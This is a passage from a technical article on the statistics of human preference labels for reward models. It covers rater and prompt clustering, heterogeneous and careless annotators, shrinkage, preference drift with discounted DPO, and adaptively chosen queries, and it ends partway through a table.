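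The value 0.1 is an assumption, since Ouyang and colleagues do not report how much their labelers' rates varied. Only the part of a rater's taste that persists across queries contributes to $\tau$. If a rater's departures from the average were unrelated from one query to the next, as Sun and Shen assume, $\tau$ would be zero and only the label term would remain. Independent labels from a few hundred people, with several queries each, would be enough to estimate $\tau$.

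Unequal workloads make the problem worse. If rater $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the labels, the rater term becomes $\tau^2\sum_k w_k^2$. If 10 of the 40 labelers did three quarters of the work, the pool would be equivalent to about 17 labelers with equal loads, and the rater term would rise to 2.4 points. Averaging within each rater first and then across raters gives every rater equal weight, but the size of the pool still limits how small the rater term can be. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this weighting to a set of 44 cases so that prolific annotators do not dominate, and the category averages move by less than one point.

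The same calculation applies to a weight in a linear reward model, where $\tau$ is now the spread of that weight across raters. If the raters are a random sample and the pooled model is correct, only the claimed error rate is wrong, and calculating it from the number of raters instead of the number of comparisons corrects it. But if the 40 raters do not represent the population the developer cares about, the estimate converges to the wrong value.

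### Raters and prompts at the same time

When several raters judge the same prompts, each comparison is dependent on others by the same rater and on others with the same prompt, and the groups by rater and the groups by prompt are not nested in each other.

Two-way clustered standard errors extend the sandwich formula $H^{-1}GH^{-1}$ used for split rankings. The variance of the total gradient is a sum over all pairs of comparisons, and the only pairs that should contribute are those that share a rater or a prompt. So one computes

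$$G=G_{\text{rater}}+G_{\text{prompt}}-G_{\text{both}}.$$

$G_{\text{rater}}$ sums the gradients within each rater before squaring, and $G_{\text{prompt}}$ does the same within each prompt. The last term removes the pairs that share both a rater and a prompt, which would otherwise count twice.

In InstructGPT, most comparisons had only one labeler. If each prompt goes to one labeler, $G_{\text{prompt}}$ and $G_{\text{both}}$ are the same, and clustering by labeler alone also covers the dependence within rankings. Prompts from the same customer can still be related, so a careful analysis might cluster by labeler and customer. The method relies on many groups of each kind. Forty labelers may be enough for a rough standard error, but with five or ten the estimate of $G_{\text{rater}}$ is very noisy and usually too small.

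Random effects put the groups into the model instead. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses them for a study in which seven annotators chose between pairs of stories, one of them by a reasoning model. The probability that annotator $a$ prefers the reasoning model's story in pair $i$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{logit}P(y_{ia}=1)=\beta_0+u_i+v_a,$$

where logit is the inverse of the logistic function and $u_i$ and $v_a$ are normal variables with variances estimated from the data. A large $u_i$ means that one story is clearly better, which moves all seven votes together. A large $v_a$ means that the annotator generally favours the reasoning model, which moves all of that annotator's votes.

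The study's 420 votes on overall preference are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 7 percentage points when the analysis accounts only for grouping by pair. If the annotators' individual preference rates had a standard deviation of 0.1, the detectable difference would be about 13 points, because variation among the seven annotators would add more uncertainty than variation among the votes.

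*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives a more extreme example, using ratings instead of comparisons. Three people rated the outputs of eight systems on 290 items. The systems appear to differ clearly when the variation between them is divided by the leftover noise in individual ratings, which gives an F ratio of 18.62 and a p-value below $10^{-16}$. But the three raters consistently favoured different systems, and when the variation between systems is divided by that disagreement instead, the F ratio is only 0.59 and the p-value is 0.76. The second test is the right one for learning what people in general prefer, and by that test the data do not identify a winner.

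*Who and What?* (2026), a study of variation in annotation, recommends considering random effects in any annotation task, even if they are weak. Its models include random intercepts, which capture each annotator's baseline, but leave out random slopes. For a reward model the slopes matter more. A generous rater scores both responses higher, so the generosity cancels in a comparison. Extra weight on length does not cancel when the responses differ in length, so each rater needs a separate weight vector $\theta_k=\theta^\star+b_k$, with $b_k$ random. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimated the spread of both intercepts and slopes across workers in datasets with about 100 workers each, and suggested mixed-effects logistic models for head-to-head comparisons.

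Fitting random slopes for all the weights of a large network would be impractical, but a developer can resample whole labelers with replacement, refit the reward model on each resample, and see how much the scores change. OpenAI's five-group test also keeps each labeler's comparisons together, on one side of the split.

### The average of unlike raters

Clustered standard errors correct the uncertainty around the pooled estimate but do not change the estimate. When raters differ, the Bradley-Terry model generally does not describe the pooled labels, even if it describes each rater exactly.

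Suppose all raters agree on the scores but differ in how closely they follow them. When the score difference is $d$, half choose the better response with probability $\sigma(3d)$ and the other half with probability $\sigma(0.3d)$. Let responses $A$, $B$ and $C$ have scores 2, 1 and 0. In the pooled labels, $A$ beats $B$ 76% of the time, and $B$ beats $C$ equally often. Bradley-Terry scores that match those two rates imply that $A$ beats $C$ 91% of the time. The true rate is 82%, because the less careful half still often chooses $C$ over $A$.

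The same holds for other numbers. If raters have positive sharpness $\beta_k$, the pooled preference probability is the average of $\sigma(\beta_k d)$. Near $d=0$, its log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average sharpness. For large $d$, nearly all the remaining mistakes come from the least sharp raters, so the rate approaches the lowest sharpness in the pool. A logistic curve's log-odds rise at a constant rate, so the pooled probability can follow a logistic curve only if all raters are equally sharp.

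The damage is greater when raters value different things. For example, three equally large groups might each follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. One group ranks the responses $A$, $B$, $C$, another $B$, $C$, $A$, and the last $C$, $A$, $B$. In the pooled labels, $A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$ and $C$ beats $A$, each 59% of the time, so no single set of scores fits the pool even though one fits each rater.

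The closest Bradley-Terry fit then depends on which labelers judged which comparisons, as well as on the comparison distribution. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, so the mix of people who labeled programming prompts probably differs from the mix who labeled poems.

A common fix is to estimate how closely each rater's choices follow the shared scores. In the models that Liu and colleagues survey, rater $k$ prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability $\sigma(\beta_k d)$, where a larger $\beta_k$ means closer agreement with those scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets $\beta_k$ depend on contextual information and alternates between fitting it and fitting the reward model. It derives the large-sample distribution of the reward estimates and uses it to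 construct confidence intervals. To choose cautiously among several responses, it picks the one whose interval has the highest lower end, rather than the one with the highest estimate.

The sharpness model addresses the example with sharpness 3 and 0.3. It cannot represent the three groups with different rankings, because raters with positive sharpness all put the responses in the same order. Any lasting tastes that the model doesn't capture also still affect the labels, so an interval that ignores them would still be too narrow.

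### Real disagreement and careless labels

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often annotators disagreed in two datasets with several judgements per pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone expressed a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

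The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. These figures rest on the researchers' judgements about why other people disagreed, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

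Disagreement alone is not enough to show that annotators have stable tastes. Half the population might firmly prefer $A$ and half firmly prefer $B$, or everyone might be indifferent and flip a coin. If every label comes from a new random person, each label independently favors $A$ with probability 0.5 in both cases, so even four labels per pair can't tell them apart. That requires the same person's answer twice or a measure of how strongly people feel. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 both record strength of preference. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, which is hard to explain by indifference.

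Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models and tested whether small score gaps identified the disputed pairs. Their measure was the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Models trained on every annotator's label scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible model should give each response in an evenly divided pair about a 50% chance of being preferred, so either there was too little data or a single score per response was too rigid.

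Their alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score, with the variance representing the spread of opinion. It raised the measure to 0.62 and 0.58 and predicted preferences about as accurately as the ordinary models. It can flag some pairs for special treatment but does not identify which raters hold which view.

Some disagreement is plain carelessness. In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, the model of an annotator is simple: with probability $\eta$ the annotator judges a comparison properly, and otherwise flips a coin. The preference probability changes from $\sigma(d)$ to

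$$\eta\,\sigma(d)+\frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

With $\eta=0.8$, even an obviously better response wins at most 90% of the time. True score differences of 1, 2 and 4 look like differences of 0.78, 1.42 and 2.05, so their order stays the same but larger differences shrink more.

The usual remedy, having an expert check a sample of the labels, takes many samples because careful annotators also disagree with experts. If the annotator's and the expert's preference probabilities are both 0.7 on a typical pair, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time and one with $\eta=0.8$ agrees 56.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues calculate that even a checker who knew the true preference probabilities would need between 100 and 500 samples per annotator on three of four datasets. For someone who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's labels.

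They propose showing annotators some comparisons twice. If a careful annotator gives the same answer 95% of the time, one with $\eta=0.8$ does so 86% of the time, and this difference is much easier to detect. The method assumes that people have settled opinions. If each careful label were a fresh draw from the population's preferences, as in the usual Bradley-Terry account, careful annotators would often contradict themselves on close pairs.

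A weakness is that careless labelers do not always answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading it would be perfectly consistent and would pass. These labels also harm a reward model more than random ones, because they push the weight on length in the same direction every time.

### Shrinkage toward the average

If raters differ, one could fit a separate model for each, but most raters supply too few labels. Shrinkage is the standard compromise. It combines a rater's own estimate with the population average and gives the rater's estimate the weight

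$$\omega_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_k},$$

where $V_k$ is the sampling variance of that estimate. With $\tau=0.1$ and a preference rate near 0.5, a rater with 25 labels gets a weight of one half. A rater with 825 labels, an equal share of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, gets 0.97. So the method matters most for datasets with many people and few labels from each.

Raj applies shrinkage to PRISM, whose participants also score responses from 0 to 100. A shared reward model produces a score $\hat r$, and a line $\alpha_k\hat r+\beta_k$ converts it to rater $k$'s scale. (Here $\beta_k$ is the rater's baseline, not the sharpness in the earlier model.) The method shrinks each rater's slope and baseline toward the population values. Across 1,394 raters, the typical error on held-out scores was 25.52 points with one line for everyone and 23.33 with shrinkage, a reduction of 8.58%. Separate lines without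 shrinkage gave 23.73, so most of the reduction came from fitting a separate line for each rater.

The accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without the adjustment, because an increasing line never changes which of two responses scores higher, and the baseline cancels in a comparison. The method corrects for how people use a rating scale, not for disagreements about which response is better. Part of the gain remained even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information. The method also made predictions worse for two of three Llama-family models trained to score coherence.

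Raj tested whether six participant characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, accounted for the differences between raters' lines. Only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained about 2% of the variation in baselines. Developers who stored demographic groups instead of rater identifiers would therefore lose nearly all the information about these differences.

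### The case for pooling

Pooling requires one model instead of hundreds, and it works for new users whose tastes nobody has measured. A company that ships one assistant to everyone has to compromise between their preferences, and an average is an obvious choice. If each label comes from a new rater drawn at random, that average is the population's, and a generalization bound applies. InstructGPT's 2.8-point drop in accuracy on unfamiliar labelers also suggests that rater differences may not hurt prediction much within a fairly uniform workforce.

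However, that argument depends mainly on raters being sampled i.i.d. A screened pool of 40 raters gives the average preferences of those 40, weighted by how many comparisons each one judged. Even the true population average can conflict with what most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer $A$, choosing it with probability 0.6, and 40% strongly prefer $B$, choosing it with probability 0.9. The pooled preference probability for $A$ is 0.40, so the reward model ranks $B$ first although most people prefer $A$. Some would defend this result because it reflects the strength of people's preferences, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

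Ouyang and colleagues say that an average may be undesirable when a response particularly affects a minority group, whose preferences might deserve more weight. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list other possible targets, including separate scores for subgroups, personal scores and aggregates that are robust to disagreement. They regard valid inference as largely an open problem when data are collected adaptively and raters differ.

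Pooling is still a reasonable default for a single assistant if the developer recruits widely and keeps the rater identifiers. Without the identifiers, the developer can't tell whether 33,000 labels came from 40 people or 33,000. Keeping them lets the developer fit one pooled model, compute its uncertainty by rater, and reweight the labels later if the target changes.

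## Preferences that change between collection dates

To explain why one person's labels differ between March and September, a developer needs the date $t$ of each comparison as well as the rater's identifier. Labels from the same afternoon may be alike because of a passing mood, even though the rater's preferences are stable over the year. Those labels are then less informative than the same number of independent comparisons. But if the preferences themselves change, old comparisons reflect preferences that people no longer have, and collecting more of them does not help.

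### Moods and mixing

Suppose a rater alternates between two moods. The rater prefers the longer of two responses with probability 0.9 in the first mood and 0.3 in the second, and the mood switches with probability 0.1 after each label. Both moods are equally common in the long run, so the overall rate is 0.6. A few votes in a row for longer responses suggest that the rater is in the first mood and will probably stay in it a little longer, so neighbouring labels are dependent. Knowing the rater's current mood is almost no help in predicting the label fifty comparisons later.

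This sequence is stationary, which means that a run of consecutive labels has the same joint distribution wherever it starts. It is also mixing, which means that dependence fades with distance in time. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, measure this by a coefficient that they take from the statistician Bin Yu:

$$\beta(k)=\sup_n\;\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{A}\big|P(A\mid\text{everything up to time }n)-P(A)\big|\Big],$$

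where $A$ ranges over events that concern only times $n+k$ and later. The coefficient is the most that knowledge of the past can change the probability of anything at least $k$ steps ahead, on average over possible pasts. A sequence is β-mixing if $\beta(k)$ goes to zero. For the moody rater it is at most $0.8^k/2$, which is 0.05 at $k=10$ and 0.000007 at $k=50$.

In the earlier example, a single rater gave every label and had a permanent rate of either 0.9 or 0.3. There $\beta(k)$ stays at 1/2 however large $k$ is, because past labels show which rate the rater has, and the same rate applies to all later labels. Mixing therefore accounts for passing moods but not for lasting differences within a small pool of labelers.

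The standard way to get a bound from mixing data goes back to Sergei Bernstein in 1927. Take 10,000 labels in order of date, cut them into 200 blocks of 50, and keep every other block. The 100 kept blocks now have gaps of 50 labels between them. A lemma of Yu's from 1994 limits the error from pretending that these blocks are independent: the probability of any event changes by at most

$$(100-1)\,\beta(50)\approx 0.0007.$$

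Labels within a block can depend on each other in any way, because the argument treats the block's average loss as one observation. The ordinary i.i.d. theory then applies to 100 observations. The same argument applies to the other 100 blocks, so all the data are used, but the sample size in the bound is 100 rather than 10,000. This makes the bound's sampling-error term ten times as large. *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, by Mohri and Rostamizadeh, extends the Rademacher bounds described earlier to stationary β-mixing data.

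The penalty is much larger than the dependence in the moody rater's labels requires. Two of that rater's labels $k$ steps apart have correlation $0.375\times0.8^k$. This gives a design effect of 4, so the 10,000 labels estimate the average rate about as precisely as 2,500 independent ones would. The block argument, like the bound for split rankings, covers the worst case. It also requires dependence to fade quickly. If moods lasted 1,000 labels on average instead of 10, Yu's penalty for blocks of 50 would be about 45, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Blocks of 1,000 would reduce the penalty to 0.27 but leave only five blocks.

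For stable training procedures, Mohri and Rostamizadeh instead drop $b$ labels next to the point of interest, so that the remaining labels are nearly independent of it. If replacing one label changes the loss on any example by at most $s$, and no loss exceeds $M$, the expected error changes by at most $bs+\beta(b)M$. The first term bounds the effect of dropping labels, and the second bounds the effect of the remaining dependence. A larger $b$ raises the first term and lowers the second.

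They also point out that "error on future data" has two meanings when data are dependent. It can refer to error on the next labels, which still reflect the annotators' current mood, or on labels collected so much later that they are independent of the training sample. They bound the first kind of error, while most earlier work bounded the second.

The discussion so far assumes that preference probabilities stay fixed. Under that assumption, correlated dates slow convergence, and one can correct for this by counting blocks or estimating the design effect instead of counting labels. If the distribution changes over time, then, as Mohri and Rostamizadeh note, a model's expected error depends on when it is measured, and it's no longer obvious which error a generalization bound should cover. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2017) later studied non-stationary processes, but any theorem must assume some limit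 on how far the future may differ from the past.

### A test split that hides the change

Suppose all labels are independent, and raters prefer $A$ to $B$ with probability 0.8 in the first half of a dataset and 0.4 in the second. The pooled share for $A$ tends to 0.6, so the fitted score difference tends to $\log(0.6/0.4)=+0.41$. The difference that matches current preferences is $\log(0.4/0.6)=-0.41$. The reward model therefore ranks the two responses in the wrong order for current users, however many comparisons each half contains.

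In the proof for linear rewards, the change in preferences violates the condition that every $V_i$ has mean zero under one weight vector. The old labels are all biased toward $A$ relative to today's weights. A generalization bound would still hold for new comparisons drawn from the same half-and-half mixture of dates, but future comparisons won't come from that mixture.

Testing on a random sample of the records does not reveal the problem. If the developer sets aside a random tenth, 60% of its labels favour $A$. The model predicts 0.6, so it is right 60% of the time and has a log-loss of 0.67, the lowest that any model without dates could reach. If the developer instead sets aside the last tenth by date, the model trains on the rest and predicts 0.62. It is then right only 40% of the time, and its log-loss is 0.77, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 0.5.

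If a developer trains a reward model on earlier comparisons and tests it on later ones, the later prompts may be harder, so the developer should also test it on a random sample held out from the training period and compare the two results. Leaving a gap between the training and test dates keeps short-lived preferences from raising the model's test accuracy. A drop in accuracy on the later comparisons shows only that something changed, which could be the raters' tastes, the mix of raters or prompts, or the responses, if retrained models wrote the later ones.

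### Discounting old comparisons

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest treatment of drift in preference training. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A response's implicit score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model.

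They replace the Bradley-Terry model with a dynamic version in which scores carry a date,

$$P(z=1\mid x,A,B,t)=\sigma\big(r(x,A,t)-r(x,B,t)\big),$$

and aim for the scores at the current date $T$. Every training comparison comes from one of the earlier dates $1,\dots,T-1$. Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the log-loss of a comparison from date $t$ by $\zeta^{T-1-t}$, where the discount $\zeta$ lies between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons count in full, and older ones count for less and less.

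To see what this does, spread the 0.8/0.4 example over 100 dates with 100 comparisons each.

| Discount $\zeta$ | Weight on the second half | Fitted probability for $A$ | Fitted score difference | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 50% | 0.60 | +0.41 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 62% | 0.55 | +0.20 | 9,200 |
| 0.95 | 93% | 0.43 | −0.29 | 3,900 |
| 0.80 | 100% | 0.40 | −0.41 | 900 |

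A mild discount on older comparisons still ranks $A$ first. A strong discount removes the bias but discards nine tenths of the information and narrows the pool of raters to those working at the end. The right discount depends on how fast preferences change, which the developer usually doesn't know.

For the theory, Son and colleagues assume linear scores with weights $\theta_t^\star$ at date $t$, and limit the total drift by a known budget:

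$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big\|\theta^\star_{t+1}-\theta^\star_t\big\|\le B.$$

The weights may creep or jump, so long as the steps add up to no more than $B$. Each date must supply at least some minimum number of comparisons and at most $\bar m$. The proof begins by splitting the gap between a label and its current probability into two parts,

$$z_i-\sigma(\theta_T^{\star\top}u_i)=\big[z_i-\sigma(\theta_{t_i}^{\star\top}u_i)\big]+\big[\sigma(\theta_{t_i}^{\star\top}u_i)-\sigma(\theta_T^{\star\top}u_i)\big].$$

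The first bracket is the familiar noise $V_i$, with mean zero at the date of the label. The second is the effect of drift. Bounding them separately, and setting the scale of the implicit score to 1, they get

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta_T^\star\|\le 2\sqrt\lambda\,W+\underbrace{\frac{2C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\frac{16LR\,\bar m}{T(1-\zeta)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{d\,\bar m}{n}}\;B}_{\text{tracking}}.$$

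$\gamma$ is again the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed range, $R$ is the ratio of its largest slope to its smallest, and the norm weights each query by its discount. The learning term comes from the same concentration inequality that Zhu and colleagues used. Son and colleagues again assume that the label noise is i.i.d., so discounting addresses drift but not the dependence between comparisons that come from one prompt's ranking or a small pool of raters.

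With $\zeta=1-\sqrt{B/(dT)}$, they conclude that the policy's loss in expected score is of order $d\sqrt B\,n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ when preferences are stationary. Halving the loss therefore takes about 16 times as much data, instead of four times.

This conclusion cannot hold for every drift that the budget allows. Suppose the preference probability stays at 0.8 on every training date and falls to 0.4 on date $T$. The total drift is finite, but the training data are the same as if nothing had changed, so no method could detect the fall. Yet the bound goes to zero as $n$ grows. The problem is in the tracking term, where the proof uses an inequality that holds when summed evenly over all the dates on which a change might occur. The inequality fails for a change near the end, because it would require $T$ times a positive quantity to be at most two. A rough calculation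 does support the rate if the drift is spread evenly over the period. The bias then shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, and the sampling noise, which dominates, shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$.

A fixed budget is also a generous assumption, because it means that preferences change more slowly per month the longer one collects data. If they change at a steady pace, $B$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound $d\sqrt B\,n^{-1/4}$ grows instead of shrinking. This makes sense because only comparisons from a recent window are then useful, and collecting for another year at the same rate doesn't enlarge that window.

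### Simulated drift in the experiments

Son and colleagues constructed all the drift in their experiments. None of it comes from observing people whose preferences changed.

The simplest test uses linear scores with eight weights and 20 comparisons on each of 100 dates. The weights stay fixed for the first third of the dates, rotate gradually during the second, and stay fixed again for the last. Plain DPO fails to learn the final preferences. Discounting gives accuracy above 80% for any $\zeta$ from 0.5 to 0.97, a range that includes the value of about 0.94 given by the theorem's formula. A sliding window, which drops everything older than a cutoff, reaches similar accuracy but is more sensitive to the choice of cutoff.

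The other tests train a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. One starts from real survey answers on global issues and shifts the preference probabilities step by step from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The survey answers are real, but the change over time is simulated. Discounting kept accuracy above 60%, while the accuracy of methods that ignore dates fell to around 55%. Adding the date to the prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the trend itself, made little difference.

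In another test, one existing reward model labels the early comparisons and a different one labels the late ones. The accuracy gap between discounting and plain DPO reached 20 points when nearly all the labels flipped and the switch came late. The two performed about equally well when no more than 70% of the labels flipped, including when there was no drift at all. This suggests that discounting does little harm when it isn't needed. But it's doubtful that ordinary raters reverse anywhere near 70% of their judgments.

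The last test replaced a score for helpfulness with a score for safety. When the change was gradual, discounting gained more than 10 points. For sudden changes, Son and colleagues set the discount with a formula that includes the date of the switch, but a developer who knew that date could drop the older data instead.

### Asking the same people again

The most direct evidence of how much real preferences change comes from asking people to judge the same thing more than once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked who should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within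 about two weeks.

Participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If each answer is an independent draw, two answers from one person to the same comparison would differ 11% to 32% of the time. Answers were most consistent on the easiest comparisons, where seven of eight features favoured one patient.

These figures don't show that preferences drifted. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who prefers one response with a fixed probability of 0.9 will still choose the other 10% of the time. That rate is higher when the two responses are more closely matched. The measure also pools repeats from the same session with repeats from different sessions, so it can't separate noise from changes in preference.

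Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of change by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between two sessions' models fell as the time between them grew. The correlation was only −0.12, but it was highly significant because there were so many pairs of sessions. They also trained models on one session and tested them on the later ones. Among 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, errors increased with distance from the training session in three of four cases, and the fourth fell just short of significance. The increase was smaller for everyone else. This suggests some real change in preferences within two weeks, although the researchers selected the unstable group using the same answers, which probably exaggerates the effect.

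Another of their measures, the running total of squared changes in feature importance from one session to the next, is less convincing. It rises steeply over time in the unstable group, but a running total of squares can never fall, and with 60 answers per session, the estimated importances would change between sessions even for a person whose preferences were fixed.

Kidney allocation is also very different from judging chatbot answers, and two weeks is a short interval. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 participants in the PRISM dataset about two years after the original study. By then, the share of them using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Yet when participants saw the statement they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited it, usually lightly.

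That is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because people tend to agree with their own words when they see them, and their choices can change while the general statements meant to guide those choices stay the same. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that the priorities people stated in the original PRISM data did not predict how strongly they rewarded measurable features such as length. There were stable differences between people in the weight they gave to length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate that weight well. Detecting a change in it would be harder still.

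The PRISM-X experiment amounts to a test split with a two-year gap. Kirk and colleagues trained models on the 2023 preferences and had the same people choose among unlabeled responses from four models in 2025. A model trained on everyone's pooled preferences won 28.5% of the choices and one adapted to the individual won 31.8%, compared with 22.0% for the model both started from. So the old data was still useful. However, part of the advantage came from longer responses, and the study had no model trained on fresh preferences, so it can't show how much value the old data had lost.

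After each set of conversations, participants both rated and ranked the four models. The two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time, even though they were at most minutes apart. This is a benchmark for noise, so if favourites changed about a third of the time between two dates, that would not by itself be evidence of drift.

### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels record no preference at all. They draw on survey research that began in 1964 with Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were only weakly related. People answer to be cooperative, or make up a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

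In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had scored very similar prompts and responses. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The text was identical in 44 of those 136 cases, and the researchers attributed 25 of the 44 to the absence of any real attitude and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common the problem is. Scores are also less stable than comparisons, where a rater's generosity cancels out.

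A missing preference need not be a problem for the theorems. If a rater has no view about two greetings and picks one at random, the preference probability is fixed at 0.5, and the reward model learns that the greetings are equally good. Problems arise when the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as wording. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, 17% of ratings for equivalent prompts with different wording were more than 30 points apart. One person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. A reward model trained on such labels can learn the effect of wording as if it were a value.

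Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks $A$ in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object that standard noise models treat this person the same as someone with no view. They add that the errors in the harm ratings don't cancel, since the less consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on average. That figure warrants caution because annotators who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

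### Drift, noise and new instructions

A developer who wants to know whether preferences have drifted can repeat queries both within a date and across dates. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be a person's preference probabilities for one query on two dates. Two independent answers from the same date agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and two answers from different dates agree with probability $p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Subtracting the second from the average of the first over the two dates leaves exactly

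$$(p_1-p_2)^2.$$

Pure noise produces no gap between same-date and cross-date agreement on average, however inconsistent the rater is. In the 0.8/0.4 example, same-date answers agree 60% of the time on average and cross-date answers 44%. The gap of 0.16 is the square of the difference between 0.8 and 0.4. A mood that lasts all day also produces a gap, but that gap stops growing once the dates are far enough apart for the mood to have faded, whereas steady drift keeps widening it. Raters who remember their earlier answers will inflate same-date agreement, so the repeated questions need to be disguised.

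Small changes are hard to detect this way. A drop from 0.8 to 0.7 gives a gap of only 0.01, and distinguishing that from zero with reasonable confidence would take nearly 19,000 repeated pairs of each kind. If most people move in the same direction, putting a fixed set of queries to a fresh random sample of raters at regular intervals needs far fewer labels. About 200 independent labels per date are enough to detect a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in the overall share. This method cannot detect changes that cancel out across people, but those matter less for a pooled reward model.

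Neither check can distinguish a change in labelers' preferences from a change in their task. If a company tells its labelers in June to put safety ahead of helpfulness, labels on the same queries may flip even though nobody's preferences have changed. Son and colleagues' switch from a helpfulness score to a safety score resembles this case more than it resembles drift. Because the date of the change is known, the developer doesn't need to guess a discount and can instead record the version of the instructions with each comparison and treat it as part of the query. If some labelers use the old version and others use the new one on the same queries during the same week, the difference between their labels isolates the effect of the instructions.

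Annotators can also interpret the same instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each may label consistently, so querying the same annotator repeatedly won't reveal the difference. But if the workforce turns over, the average label can drift even though no individual's preferences have changed.

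Even when the change is real, the newest preference is not always the one to aim for. Many of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been getting tired. Discounting the early answers is right in the first case, but in the second it gives the most weight to the least careful judgments. Keswani and colleagues conclude that one can't tell which it was from the choices alone and has to ask people for their reasons.

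## Queries chosen in light of earlier answers

Earlier labels may influence which queries come later, so comparisons can depend on each other even if preferences never change and each label comes from a new, randomly drawn rater. The proof for linear rewards ruled this out by holding the whole list of queries fixed. A different argument recovers most of the guarantee, but only for queries that raters answered.

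### Active learning and collection in rounds

In active learning, an algorithm deliberately uses the labels collected so far to choose each new query. For example, it might ask about the pair whose winner is hardest to predict with the current reward model. The aim is to use fewer labels, because human labels are expensive and even 15 responses form 105 pairs.

Collecting labels in rounds has a similar effect, perhaps unintentionally. A developer gathers labels, fits a reward model, trains the language model on its scores, and uses the new language model to write the responses for the next round. The first round's labels therefore affect the second round's queries. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) write in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, citing papers from 2022 and 2023, that such iteration substantially improved Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. Theorists usually study a version in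 which prompts are drawn at random from a fixed set and the current model writes both responses, so the prompts can be i.i.d. even though the queries, which include the responses, are not.

Some recent methods use earlier answers both to generate new responses and to choose which pairs people label. In *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the latest language model writes several pairs of responses to every prompt at the start of each round. An algorithm picks the batch of pairs about which the model's implicit score is most uncertain, people label the batch, and DPO updates the model. The uncertainty measure uses gradients, which tend to be smaller for longer texts, so Lin and colleagues rescale every gradient to the same magnitude. Without that step, the comparison distribution would tilt toward short responses for reasons unrelated to what raters think of them.

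Collecting comparisons in rounds can also preserve an early mistake. Suppose the first labels happen to overstate how much people like long answers. The retrained model then writes long answers to everything, so the two answers in each of the next round's pairs hardly differ in length, and the new labels contain almost no information that could correct the reward model's weight on length.

### A biased share from fair labels

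Suppose $A$ and $B$ are equally good, so each label favours $A$ with probability 0.5. The learner asks for one label, and asks for a second only if the first favours $A$.

| Winners, in order | Probability | Share of wins for $A$ |
|---|---|---|
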